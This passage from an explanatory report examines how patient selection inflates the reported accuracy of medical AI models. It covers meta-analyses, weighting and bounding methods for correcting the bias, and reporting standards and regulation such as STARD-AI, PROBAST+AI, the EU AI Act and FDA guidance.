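| Selected patients | 11 | 0.89 (0.80 to 0.94) | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.96) |
| Unselected patients | 11 | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.90) | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.95) |
| Selection not stated | 7 | 0.93 (0.84 to 0.97) | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.95) |
| Internal test set | 14 | 0.94 (0.88 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.94) |
| External test set | 16 | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.91) | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.95) |

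The intervals for selected and unselected patients overlap widely, and the review made no formal comparison. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference in sensitivity. This does not rule out an effect of selection, because with so few studies and so much variation between them, the review could have reliably detected only a gap of around 10 percentage points or more.

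The intervals for internal and external test sets also overlap, but the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.03, so this difference is less likely to be due to chance, although two studies contributed to both groups. It may have little to do with where the test data came from, because 11 of the 16 external test sets were of the spine and none of the 14 internal ones were, according to the review's list of studies. Spine fractures had the lowest pooled sensitivity of any body part, at 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the skull and 0.92 for the ribs.

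The apparent effect of selection disappears when the comparison is limited to external tests on the spine. Average sensitivity was 79% in the seven studies of unselected patients and 74% in the four studies of selected patients. These are simple averages of a few studies, so they don't show that selection lowers sensitivity, but they do cast doubt on the four-point advantage for selected patients in the wider comparison.

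The group with no stated selection had the highest sensitivity, but this result is also hard to interpret. It might mean that selection is worst in poorly reported studies, as the results from Crowley and colleagues suggested. But six of the group's seven studies used internal test sets, the seventh tested the skull, and none included spine fractures, which are harder to detect. One of the six, which found every pelvic fracture, is classed elsewhere in the review as a study of selected patients.

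The sensitivity of a single product can vary widely even among studies of unselected patients. Four studies tested C-Spine, commercial software for detecting neck fractures. Its sensitivity was 55%, 76% and 90% in the three studies with unselected patients, and 72% in the one with selected patients. The lowest figure came from a study of 1,904 patients with a fracture prevalence of 6.4%, in which the software missed 55 of 122 fractures. The 35-percentage-point spread among the unselected studies, whatever its cause, was much larger than the average difference between selected and unselected patients.

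Positive predictive value varied even more, mainly because prevalence differed. Of two rib fracture studies, both with selected patients and internal test sets, one reported 85.9% where half the patients had a fracture, and the other reported 19.5% where 3.9% did.

### Carriers of inherited anaemia

A much larger meta-analysis seems to show that selection hardly matters. In *AI‐Augmented Hematological Signatures for Equitable Detection of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemia Carriers*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) pooled 85 studies, with 133,498 participants, of models that use routine blood tests to find healthy carriers who could pass on conditions such as thalassaemia and sickle cell disease. Pooled sensitivity was 92.8% and specificity 91.5%. The team rated 35 of the studies (41%) at high risk of bias from participant selection, mainly because they used non-random samples or recruited from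 specialist centres. Yet the team reported that this changed pooled sensitivity by less than half a percentage point.

If the team removed those 35 studies and all studies had equal weight, the change would be 0.41 times the difference between the high-risk studies and the others. Sensitivity in the high-risk studies would then have been less than about 1.2 points higher than in the others, which would be good evidence that this kind of sampling does little harm in this field.

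The team may not have run this analysis, however. The paper gives the same p-value, 0.41, and cites the same supplementary table for a different analysis, in which three community studies changed the sensitivity by 0.2 points. The reassuring result may therefore concern three studies instead of 35.

Comparing studies cannot reveal a bias that most of them share, and 58 of the 85 used research-grade blood samples. Laboratories collect such samples in a standard way, transport them under good conditions and discard the poor ones. In ordinary clinics, staining can be uneven, samples can spend hours in transit and blood cells can burst.

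Only 12 studies tested samples as they came from the clinic. Ali and colleagues report that sensitivity in all 12 was 3% to 7% lower than in their research-grade counterparts. It was 86.2% instead of 91.5% in Yemen, and 82.3% instead of 89.1% in Somalia. These comparisons seem more relevant to practice than the overall sensitivity analysis, but the paper does not explain how closely the samples matched. It also places the same numbered study in Yemen in some passages and in Mali in another, so its smaller figures should be treated with some caution.

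### Models already in clinical use

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of models that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use. They compared the accuracy of AI and human practitioners on the same cases, and separated tests in the country or city where developers had built a model from tests elsewhere.

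| Place of testing | AI accuracy | Practitioners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Where developers built the model | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

AI accuracy was 8.8 points lower elsewhere, while practitioners' accuracy was only 1 point lower. The practitioners' accuracy is a rough check on case difficulty, because it should also have dropped if the cases elsewhere had been much harder. But the two rows come from different studies, with different diseases, models and practitioners, so no one observed a single model lose 8.8 points. Accuracy also depends on prevalence.

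The comparison reflects geographic distance more than selection, because a model can be tested on ordinary patients in its home city and carefully chosen ones abroad. The review's own sample is also selective. Of the 510 studies that met the standard for clinical use, Chen and colleagues excluded 339 for incomplete data on patients or performance.

The review describes AI as matching practitioners in under-represented groups and argues that it could still be valuable where specialists are scarce. The evidence for equal performance is weak. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was 76.7% accurate and practitioners were 82.2% accurate. This 5.5-point difference was not statistically significant, but only about eight of the review's patient groups came from such countries, so AI could be as accurate as practitioners there or much less accurate.

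Another review, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026), pooled 50 studies that used real-world clinical data and found an average AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.56 to 0.74). This is not directly comparable with the AUCs above 0.90 common in curated datasets, because predicting a future event from records is usually harder than seeing a disease on a scan, and there is no matching figure for the same models on curated data.

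Better comparisons would need more tests in clinical practice. Abulibdeh and colleagues studied 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

### Effect sizes by kind of selection

The table lists estimates from the literature. Estimates of the direct effects of selection come first, and those that reflect several causes come last. A plus sign means the selected data gave the higher score.

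| Kind of selection | Difference in reported score | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases, otherwise the same patients | Positive predictive value 32% instead of 3.5%; no expected change in AUC | One model on resampled images (Jaspers and colleagues) |
| Excluding poor images | Sensitivity +9.6 points | One model at one hospital (Li and colleagues) |
| Leaving out memory complaints and mild impairment | AUC about +0.10 | One model in one cohort, estimated from published means (Lu and colleagues) |
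| Recruiting mostly people tested because of symptoms | AUC +0.12 | Random split and resampled population (Coppock and colleagues) |
| Diagnosis linked to contrast agent and image quality | Balanced accuracy more than +17 points | Hospital scans before and after removing the link (the Paris dementia study) |
| Non-random sampling of people to screen | Sensitivity less than +0.5 points | Different studies, analysis unclear (Ali and colleagues) |
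| Case-control design in machine learning | Sensitivity and specificity of 82% instead of 80% | Different studies (Crowley and colleagues) |
| Excluding implants, metastases and similar cases | Sensitivity +4 points, specificity +1 point | Different studies (Husarek and colleagues) |
| Research-grade blood samples | Sensitivity +5 and +7 points | Two sites, matching unclear (Ali and colleagues) |
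| Research cohorts instead of a memory clinic | AUC +0.20 | Several causes at once (Klöppel and colleagues) |
| Testing where developers built the model | Accuracy +8.8 points | Different studies, several causes (Chen and colleagues) |

Part of the range comes from the choice of score, as the first row shows.

An exclusion rule inflates reported performance more when it removes more cases and when those cases are harder for the model. Suppose patients with implants make up 5% of people with fractures, and a model finds 50% of their fractures and 89% of everyone else's. Excluding them would raise its measured sensitivity by only 2 percentage points, from 87% to 89%. The poor images in Inner Mongolia had a much larger effect, mainly because they made up a far larger share of the cases.

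Selection that creates a shortcut can inflate reported performance by more than the share of cases removed, because the shortcut can give the model a clue about every patient in the dataset.

Comparisons between studies give smaller figures partly because they average over good and bad datasets. If selection inflated sensitivity by 20 points in one study out of ten and had no effect in the others, the average would be 2 points. Studies can also be mislabelled, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. A small average is therefore weak evidence about any particular dataset.

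A developer can often measure the effect of an exclusion rule directly by testing a modest number of excluded patients, provided the team can establish what those patients had. In a random sample of 30 excluded cases, a sensitivity near 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The formula multiplies that error by the share of cases removed, so if the rule removes 22% of cases, the estimated inflation would have a standard error of only about 2 points.

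## Correcting for selection with weights and bounds

A developer who cannot test a model on the patients a dataset left out can still try to estimate how those patients would change the results. The usual method gives extra weight to people in the dataset who belong to under-represented groups. Newer methods restrict the model to patients similar to those in the dataset, or calculate how badly it might perform on others.

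### Inverse probability weighting

This method weights each person by one divided by their chance of entering the dataset, so someone half as likely to enter counts twice as much. Suppose a target population has 5,000 better-off and 5,000 worse-off people, and a study recruits 10% of the better-off and 5% of the worse-off.

| | Better-off | Worse-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 500 | 250 | 750 |
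| People with the disease | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Cases the model finds | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Weight per person | 10 | 20 | |
| Weighted people | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Weighted cases | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Weighted cases found | 180 | 420 | 600 |

Weighting raises the estimated prevalence from 6.7% to 8% and lowers the model's estimated sensitivity from 78% to 75%, which match the population values. A developer can also use the weights in training, so that errors on worse-off people count double.

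A team that enriches a dataset on purpose knows each group's chance of entry. For volunteers, researchers have to estimate it, usually by comparing participants with a census or survey. Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, set out two assumptions behind the method:

- The researchers have measured everything that drives both selection and the outcome, and have modelled its effect on selection correctly. The data cannot confirm this.
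- Everyone in the target population had some chance of entering. If a group is wholly absent, there is nobody to give extra weight to.

Suppose worse-off people joined the study only if they felt well, and the disease affects 16% of all worse-off people rather than the 12% seen among those in the dataset. The true prevalence would be 10%, but the weighted estimate would still be 8%. Barry and colleagues warn that weighting in such cases changes the numbers and can give a false sense that the bias has gone.

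### When the reason for selection is not in the data

Selection for cardiac testing shows how much an unmeasured reason can matter. Doctors confirm a blocked coronary artery with cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test they order for only some of the patients they suspect have a blockage. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from tested patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, the same scores predicted serious cardiac events within 30 days with an AUC of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

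The AUCs are not strictly comparable because the two outcomes differ. However, a simulation in the same paper shows how collider bias can reverse a model's ranking. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors usually give a patient with a normal ECG the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms, so tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually likely to be ill.

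If ECGs are spread evenly from normal to abnormal, the simulation's published settings imply that the risk of disease in the whole population is 35% with the most normal ECG and 56% with the most abnormal. Among tested patients, the risks are 75% and 56%, respectively.

Weights based on the ECG alone would make tested patients with normal ECGs count more, but their risk would still be 75%. In the simulation, these weights made no difference. Weights that also used the hidden symptoms restored the AUC among untested patients to 0.638. A hospital could use such weights only if it had recorded those symptoms for both tested and untested patients.

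The Heckman correction, a method from econometrics, can account for some unmeasured reasons for participating. It models participation and the outcome together and estimates the correlation between their unexplained parts. This requires a variable that affects participation but not the outcome, such as a randomly assigned payment for taking part. Barry and colleagues describe a genetic study of intelligence test scores in UK Biobank in which only 3 of the 11 significant regions remained significant after the correction. The method also assumes a linear model of the outcome and normally distributed errors, so it does not transfer easily to a neural network.

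### Extreme weights

Weighting costs precision, because a few people can end up carrying most of the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 750 people in the table, the effective sample size is 10,000² / (500 × 10² + 250 × 20²), or about 667, so the loss is small. But if the study had recruited only 0.1% of worse-off people, it would have included five of them, each with a weight of 1,000. The effective sample size of the 505 participants would be about 20.

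Researchers often cap the largest weights to limit this. A cap of 100 would raise the effective sample size to about 300, but the worse-off would make up 9% of the weighted total instead of half, so much of the bias would return. Weights also vary this widely in practice. Schoeler and colleagues used a health survey to derive weights for UK Biobank that ranged from 0.02 to 50, so one participant could count 2,500 times as much as another.

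### Census weights for UK Biobank

*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* used a much larger reference group, the census records of 687,491 people of eligible age who lived near the assessment centres. The team predicted participation from ten characteristics recorded in both the census and UK Biobank, including education, housing, region and self-rated health, and from combinations of the ten.

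| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Retired | 24.9% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

The weights also corrected most of the bias in associations between these characteristics. The published paper puts the average reduction at 87% for associations between yes-or-no variables and 78% for those between variables with more values, such as age and years of education. An earlier version put the average reduction at 78%.

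This test is partly circular, because the team built the weights from the same characteristics it used to check them. When the team recalculated the weights without the two variables in an association, the new weights still removed about 69% of the bias. That figure is a better guide to how well weighting would work for a disease that the census does not record. It may still be optimistic, because the remaining characteristics predict omitted variables such as employment and home ownership fairly well. The team acknowledges that unmeasured traits such as personality may also affect who volunteers.

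For most of the lifestyle factors examined, weighting made little difference to the association with death. The exception was physical activity. Before weighting, participants who did none died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active, and after weighting the ratio was 2.03. The census doesn't record exercise, so it can't be used to check whether the second figure is closer to the truth.

Weighting the UK Biobank data reduced the effective sample size from 491,268 to an average of 156,698, or 32% of the original (24% to 41%, depending on the association). Standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.8. This loss of precision is acceptable for a common disease in a cohort this large, but less so for a rare disease or a small ethnic group. The weighted results also apply only to the people UK Biobank invited, not the whole country.

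### Predicting only for familiar patients

Chauhan and colleagues propose leaving the data as they are and limiting which patients the model makes predictions for. Their method, T-Net, trains one neural network to predict whether a patient would have entered the study and another to predict the disease. T-Net gives a prediction only if the first network classifies the patient as similar to those in the study, and otherwise refers the patient to a clinician. A variant called MT-Net performs both tasks in one network, which helps when data are scarce. Both methods need the records of people the study excluded, but not their diagnoses.

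The team tested the methods on synthetic data and on two real datasets, for diabetes and COVID-19, from which it artificially excluded patients. In the synthetic data, an uncorrected model's AUC was on average more than 7% lower in the target population than among study patients. The average drop was 3% for diabetes and 2% for COVID-19. T-Net's average AUC always stayed within 0.005 of the AUC among study patients for diabetes and within 0.002 for COVID-19.

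Methods for correcting the bias were less consistent. One reweighting method, KLIEP, nearly matched the performance among study patients on the diabetes data but did worse than no correction on the synthetic data. Another, kernel mean matching, did worse than no correction on the COVID-19 data. Imputing the missing diagnoses did worse than no correction on all three datasets.

However, the team scored T-Net only on the patients it accepted and the correction methods on all patients, so the comparison was unfair. T-Net uses the same prediction network as the uncorrected model, so the two should perform equally well on any given patient. The results show that T-Net can recognise unfamiliar patients, but they do not show that it makes better predictions.

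The synthetic data also made weighting unusually difficult. A patient's features almost completely determined both the diagnosis and entry into the study, so some kinds of patient had almost no chance of entering. According to the paper's equations, the few who did enter were those whose diagnosis the simulation had randomly reversed to imitate errors. Giving these patients large weights would have taught a model the wrong diagnosis for patients like them.

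T-Net depends on predicting who would have entered the study. Its AUC for this was within 1% to 3% of perfect on the two real datasets, where a formula based on the patients' recorded features decided who entered. Real selection is harder to predict. At the University of California, Los Angeles, for example, health records distinguished biobank participants from other patients with an AUC of 0.85.

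Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that referring unfamiliar patients to clinicians could widen health inequalities if most of these patients come from marginalised groups. They still consider referral potentially better than giving these patients unreliable predictions or withholding the model from everyone. Referral depends on a clinician being available, which is least likely where AI is meant to make up for a shortage of specialists. A hospital would also need to know what share of its patients the model would exclude, as with an image-quality filter.

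*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. It groups patients in an external dataset by how closely they resemble the patients used to develop the model, then measures performance in each group. Poor performance in the groups with the closest resemblance would suggest a cause other than a difference in patient mix.

### An upper bound on the error

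Sometimes a developer knows only part of what drove selection and has no complete records from the target population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate a limit that the model's average error there should not exceed. The developer needs three kinds of information:

- individual records from the target population for at least one characteristic that affects selection, such as age or income
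- the mean and variance, in the target population, of every other variable that might affect selection
- a dataset that records all the characteristics that affect selection, including those for which the target population offers only a mean and variance

Call the first kind of characteristic K, for known, and the remaining drivers of selection H, for hidden. The bound is:

error in target population ≤ average over the dataset of (w × φ × error)

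w = P(K) / P(K | S=1)

φ = [largest value of P(X, Y | H, K, S=1) over all values of H] / P(X, Y | K, S=1)

The first factor, w, is an ordinary inverse probability weight based on the known characteristics. The second, φ, allows for the hidden ones. Its value for each combination of features and diagnosis is based on the assumption that the combination is as common in the target population as in the hidden group where it is most common. The paper measures error as log loss, which is −ln of the model's predicted probability for the actual outcome.

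Suppose the hidden characteristic is employment, and the known characteristics have the same distribution in the dataset and the target population, so w is 1. The model's log loss is 0.2 on easy patients and 1.0 on hard ones.

| | Easy patients | Hard patients | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people | 90% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Unemployed people | 60% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Dataset, 90% employed | 87% | 13% | 0.30 |
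| Values used for the bound | 90% | 40% | 0.58 |

The log loss would be 0.52 even if everyone in the target population were unemployed, so the bound of 0.58 is safe. No real population could reach 0.58, because the bound uses the highest share of each kind of patient, and the two shares add up to 130%.

Because the developer may not know which variables belong in H, the method searches for weights that make the dataset's averages match those of the target population. It treats the variables that influence these weights as drivers of selection. It does not allow the diagnosis to be one of the hidden drivers, so it does not suit a case-control dataset.

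### Tests of the bound

Liu and colleagues took 255,612 participants in All of Us as a target population, then simulated selection by characteristics such as income, insurance and education. They trained models to predict diseases in the selected group and compared each bound with the model's true error in the whole cohort. When selection depended nonlinearly on the characteristics, the bound was valid in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the next best method, inverse probability weighting on the known characteristics. When selection was linear, the bound was valid in 91% of tasks, compared with 80% for a method that matches means and variances.

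The rival methods were at a disadvantage here because they are designed to give the most accurate estimate rather than a safe limit, and an accurate estimate will often fall slightly below the truth. In the nonlinear test, the rival methods were too low by only 0.01 on average, while the bound was too high by 0.06.

An excess of 0.06 is large for this purpose. The team tested only models whose log loss rose by at least 0.03 in the target population. If the bound is equally conservative for models that generalise well, it could wrongly flag them. The tests do not show how often this would happen.

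The team also applied the bound to real selection, using models trained on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single American hospital, with All of Us as the target population. Both datasets had the variables needed for hypertension and type 2 diabetes, and the bound came close to the true loss of performance for both conditions. This is encouraging, but the team tested only these two tasks and chose them because performance fell noticeably. All of Us is also a volunteer cohort, not a random sample of Americans.

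The third task was to predict death within eight hours. The bound indicated that performance would fall, but nobody could check this because All of Us had no matching data. The choice of target population is also odd, because a hospital would use such a model on its inpatients, not on the general public.

The bound can be too low, giving false reassurance, when the sample is small or selection is strong, because some kinds of patient are then missing from the dataset or too rare to count reliably. It also underestimated the error as much as the other methods did when the drivers of selection followed a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues provide checks for these problems, but the checks are approximate and depend on having identified the right drivers of selection.

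### Images and patients who were never recorded

All these methods work best with tables of a few well-defined variables. A census can show how many people are over 60 and rent their home, but it doesn't record what their scans look like. Calculating the bound also requires the frequency of each combination of features. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and the bound still worked in a small simulation with that many. A black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^1024 possible combinations, so almost every image in a dataset would be unique.

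Weights estimated from the images would also be useless, because networks like Dack and Dai's recognise an image's source so reliably that nearly every patient's estimated chance of entering the dataset would be close to 0 or 1.

Developers can instead calculate weights from a table of patient characteristics and apply them to the images. Chauhan and colleagues cite a study by Bradley and Nichols that used inverse probability weighting for UK Biobank's brain scans. These weights can correct the mix of ages or incomes, but they can correct a shortage of early tumours among people of the same age and income only if tumour stage is recorded in both the dataset and the target population.

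Weighting cannot correct for kinds of patients who are entirely missing from a dataset. If all the people without cancer in a pancreatic dataset are healthy volunteers, giving more weight to the older ones will not show how the model performs on patients with an inflamed pancreas. The bound has the same limitation, because it assumes that every kind of patient in the target population also appears in the dataset. T-Net could refer the missing kinds of patients to a clinician, but only if its first network had learned to recognise them as unfamiliar.

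The weighted dataset might still match the census perfectly on age, sex and income, so this check would not reveal the gap. To find out how the model performs on people with an inflamed pancreas, the developer would have to collect their scans.

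## Reporting standards and regulation

Developers can check their own dataset for missing patients, but doctors who read about the finished model know only what the developers reported. The developers' paper therefore has to explain how patients entered the study. Since 2024, researchers have agreed on several standards for reporting this. European Union law also includes a requirement for representative data, although it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

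### What a study should report

Readers can work out how much exclusions might have distorted a model's sensitivity only if the paper reports how many sick people the study excluded. If a study excluded a tenth of them and reported a sensitivity of 95%, the sensitivity among all the sick people could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. The total number of exclusions is not enough, because a filter can remove a much larger share of sick people than of healthy people, as in Li and colleagues' retinal study.

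*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such studies should report. The final version appeared in September 2025, after a consultation with more than 240 people. It adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds. The table summarises the items most relevant to selection, taken from one research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

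| Item | What authors should report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 | Entry criteria for people and for data, in the order applied, and how the team identified people | Which patients could not enter, including those with poor images |
| 9, 11 | Place, dates and source of the data | Whether the data come from routine care |
| 10 | Whether patients formed a "consecutive, random, or convenience series" | How much choice the team had |
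| 19 | How the team handled indeterminate results | What happened to ungradable cases |
| 24 | A diagram of the flow of participants | How many people each step removed |
| 26a, 26b | Severity among the sick, and alternative diagnoses among the rest | Disease spectrum |
| 28 | Whether the target condition is distributed as in the intended population | Whether the team enriched the dataset |
| 29 | How an external test set differs from the other data | How demanding the external test was |

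Item 24 of the checklist covers how many people remain but not how they differ from those who left. The diagram proposed by Ellen and colleagues would show those differences. No item covers hospital, scanner or date broken down by diagnosis, so a team could complete the checklist without disclosing that every sick patient's scan came from one machine.

The form also records where a paper covers an item, but not how well. In the completed copy, the team cites the same paragraph on demographics for both disease severity and alternative diagnoses. An editor would have to read that paragraph to find out whether it covers both properly.

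The equivalent guideline for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in its final form in April 2024 (*TRIPOD+AI statement*). It applies to models built with regression or machine learning. Authors should describe their data sources, dates and entry criteria, and how representative the data are.

The STANDING Together recommendations apply earlier, when someone creates or chooses a dataset. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the final version in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* in January 2025. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 of the 29 recommendations cover how dataset curators should document "data composition and limitations", starting with a plain-language summary. This documentation could save a lot of repeated work, because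 many teams download the same public dataset and few can find out for themselves whom its creators excluded.

### Tools for judging a study

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for people who assess prediction models, such as reviewers, regulators and hospitals. It replaced a 2019 tool in March 2025. One of its 34 questions is "Did the inclusions and exclusions of study participants result in a representative dataset?"

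Assessors judge separately whether the development data and the test data are representative. Unrepresentative development data lower the model's quality rating, while unrepresentative test data raise the risk of bias in its reported performance. Assessors also rate applicability, which is how well the participants match the intended use. A cohort from a pancreatic surgery clinic might raise no concern if the model is meant for surgeons, but serious concern if it is meant for family doctors.

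In two further questions, assessors check whether a team that balanced the classes in its training data then recalibrated the model, and whether it tested the model on data it had not balanced. Both questions are consistent with the evidence on resampling. The question about representative development data is harder to defend if assessors apply it mechanically, because they would mark down a training set enriched with typical cases even though a logit correction can adjust for the enrichment.

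Reviewers of diagnostic tests have mostly used QUADAS-2, a general tool from 2011. *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to finish a version for AI, QUADAS-AI, by the end of 2024. No final version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

*Quadas-3* (2026) updated the general tool in February and introduced the "ideal test accuracy trial", which reviewers define before they look at any study. Reviewers also rate each accuracy estimate separately rather than the study as a whole. This helps with selection bias because the same paper may report one sensitivity for all patients and another for gradable images only. In the University of Bristol's outline, reviewers also draw a flow diagram for every study.

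### How often studies comply

Most of the evidence on compliance is older than these tools. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 systematic reviews from before 2021 (the abstract gives 50). Only 36 assessed the quality of their studies, 27 with QUADAS-2. Those reviews rated 243 of 423 studies (57%) as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, compared with 37% for the flow and timing of tests, the next worst category.

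The paper separates high from unclear risk for 115 studies of CT, MRI and similar scans, and reviewers rated patient selection as high risk in 16 and unclear in 54. They couldn't tell how patients had been chosen in nearly half of these studies. An unclear rating doesn't mean the selection was poor, although machine-learning studies that didn't state their study design reported higher accuracy in the analysis by Crowley and colleagues.

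Less information is publicly available about commercial devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 1995 and 2023.

| Information in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Any details of a study | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Study sites | 127 (18.4%) |
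| Assessment of bias | 60 (8.7%) |
| Demographics of participants | 31 (4.5%) |

Of the 368 studies, 63 (17%) had a case-control design. The FDA may have seen more than it published, since a public summary does not include the whole application, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device has to rely on that summary or ask the manufacturer. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of applications reported no clinical test and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier device.

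It is still hard to say whether the new guidelines have helped, because a scoring system for compliance with TRIPOD+AI, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline (2025)*, came out only in December 2025.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must suit the people the system will be used on and the geographical and practical setting. Developers must also document where the data came from, identify gaps and work out how to address them.

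The article does not define "sufficiently" or give a figure for prevalence or severity. The standard is tied to the intended purpose, so it probably allows enriched training data, but the text is not explicit on this point.

Two other provisions could work against representative data. Datasets must be "free of errors and complete" to the best extent possible, and the easiest way to make a dataset complete is to drop patients with incomplete records. Developers may also meet the standard by combining datasets. The combined data can match the target population in age, sex and prevalence even if all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, in which case a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

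The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet bind makers of medical devices. They were due to apply to products such as medical devices from August 2027, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed this to 2 August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

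The requirement could change again before then. The amended Act lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with product law if that law gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make medical device law the main framework for these products. The European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report.

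### Guidance in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The pathway does not require a new prospective trial, so if developers tested the earlier device on selected patients, that weakness in the evidence can carry over to its successors.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it recommends that manufacturers explain in their applications, among other things, how well their data represent the device's intended patients. These are recommendations, so even a final version would not create a legal duty to use representative data.

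The guidance still seems to be a draft as of December 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices to request comments, without setting any rules.

### Trials of 1,357 authorised devices

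In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered prospective trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Only three had evaluated outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

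The true number of trials is probably higher, because the team found them through registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries and would have missed any trial the summaries did not mention. However, the paper's table classifies four of the 34 as retrospective.

The 2.5% figure does not measure how many devices were tested on representative patients, because "prospective" means only that a team planned the study before collecting the data. A prospective study can still recruit only clear-cut cases, and a retrospective study can include every consecutive patient from the previous year. Even a device that is accurate in ordinary patients may not affect their outcomes, because it may not change their treatment.

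Nearly all the trials excluded children, five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, and neurology trials often excluded people who did not speak English. Excluding children does no harm if doctors will use the device only on adults, but excluding people who don't speak English is harder to justify, since any hospital will treat some. Only nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup.

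Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers test devices on diverse, representative data before clearance, then run a prospective study with at least 500 participants around the time of clearance. A study of 500 would be larger than most of the 34 trials, but at a prevalence of 2% it would include only about 10 people with the condition, too few to measure sensitivity well unless the study deliberately recruited more of them.

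### Is disclosure enough?

One objection to reporting standards is that they disclose bias without removing it. A team could follow every item of STARD-AI and still test its model on surgical patients and healthy volunteers. The reported sensitivity and specificity would be just as inflated as if the team had ignored the standard. Researchers might also treat a sentence about limitations as a substitute for recruiting more representative patients.

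Readers can't correct for selection they don't know about. Suppose a paper reports a sensitivity of 92% and states that four in five cases were severe. A doctor at a clinic where only one in five is severe can estimate that the model's sensitivity there would be between 68% and 92%, because the model probably finds severe cases at least as often as mild ones. It would be 92% if the model finds both equally often, and 68% if it finds every severe case and 60% of mild ones. The doctor couldn't work out this range if the paper didn't report the severity mix.

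A range of 68% to 92% is still too wide for many decisions. The paper could narrow it to a single estimate by reporting sensitivity separately for severe and mild cases. Under STARD-AI, authors should report the severity mix, but they need to report analyses of how accuracy varies only if they did any. Requiring the breakdown by severity would make the reported information useful to clinics.

Reporting cannot establish a model's specificity in patients the study did not include. But if a paper states that nobody in the comparison group had pancreatitis, a hospital can test the model on its own patients with pancreatitis before relying on it.
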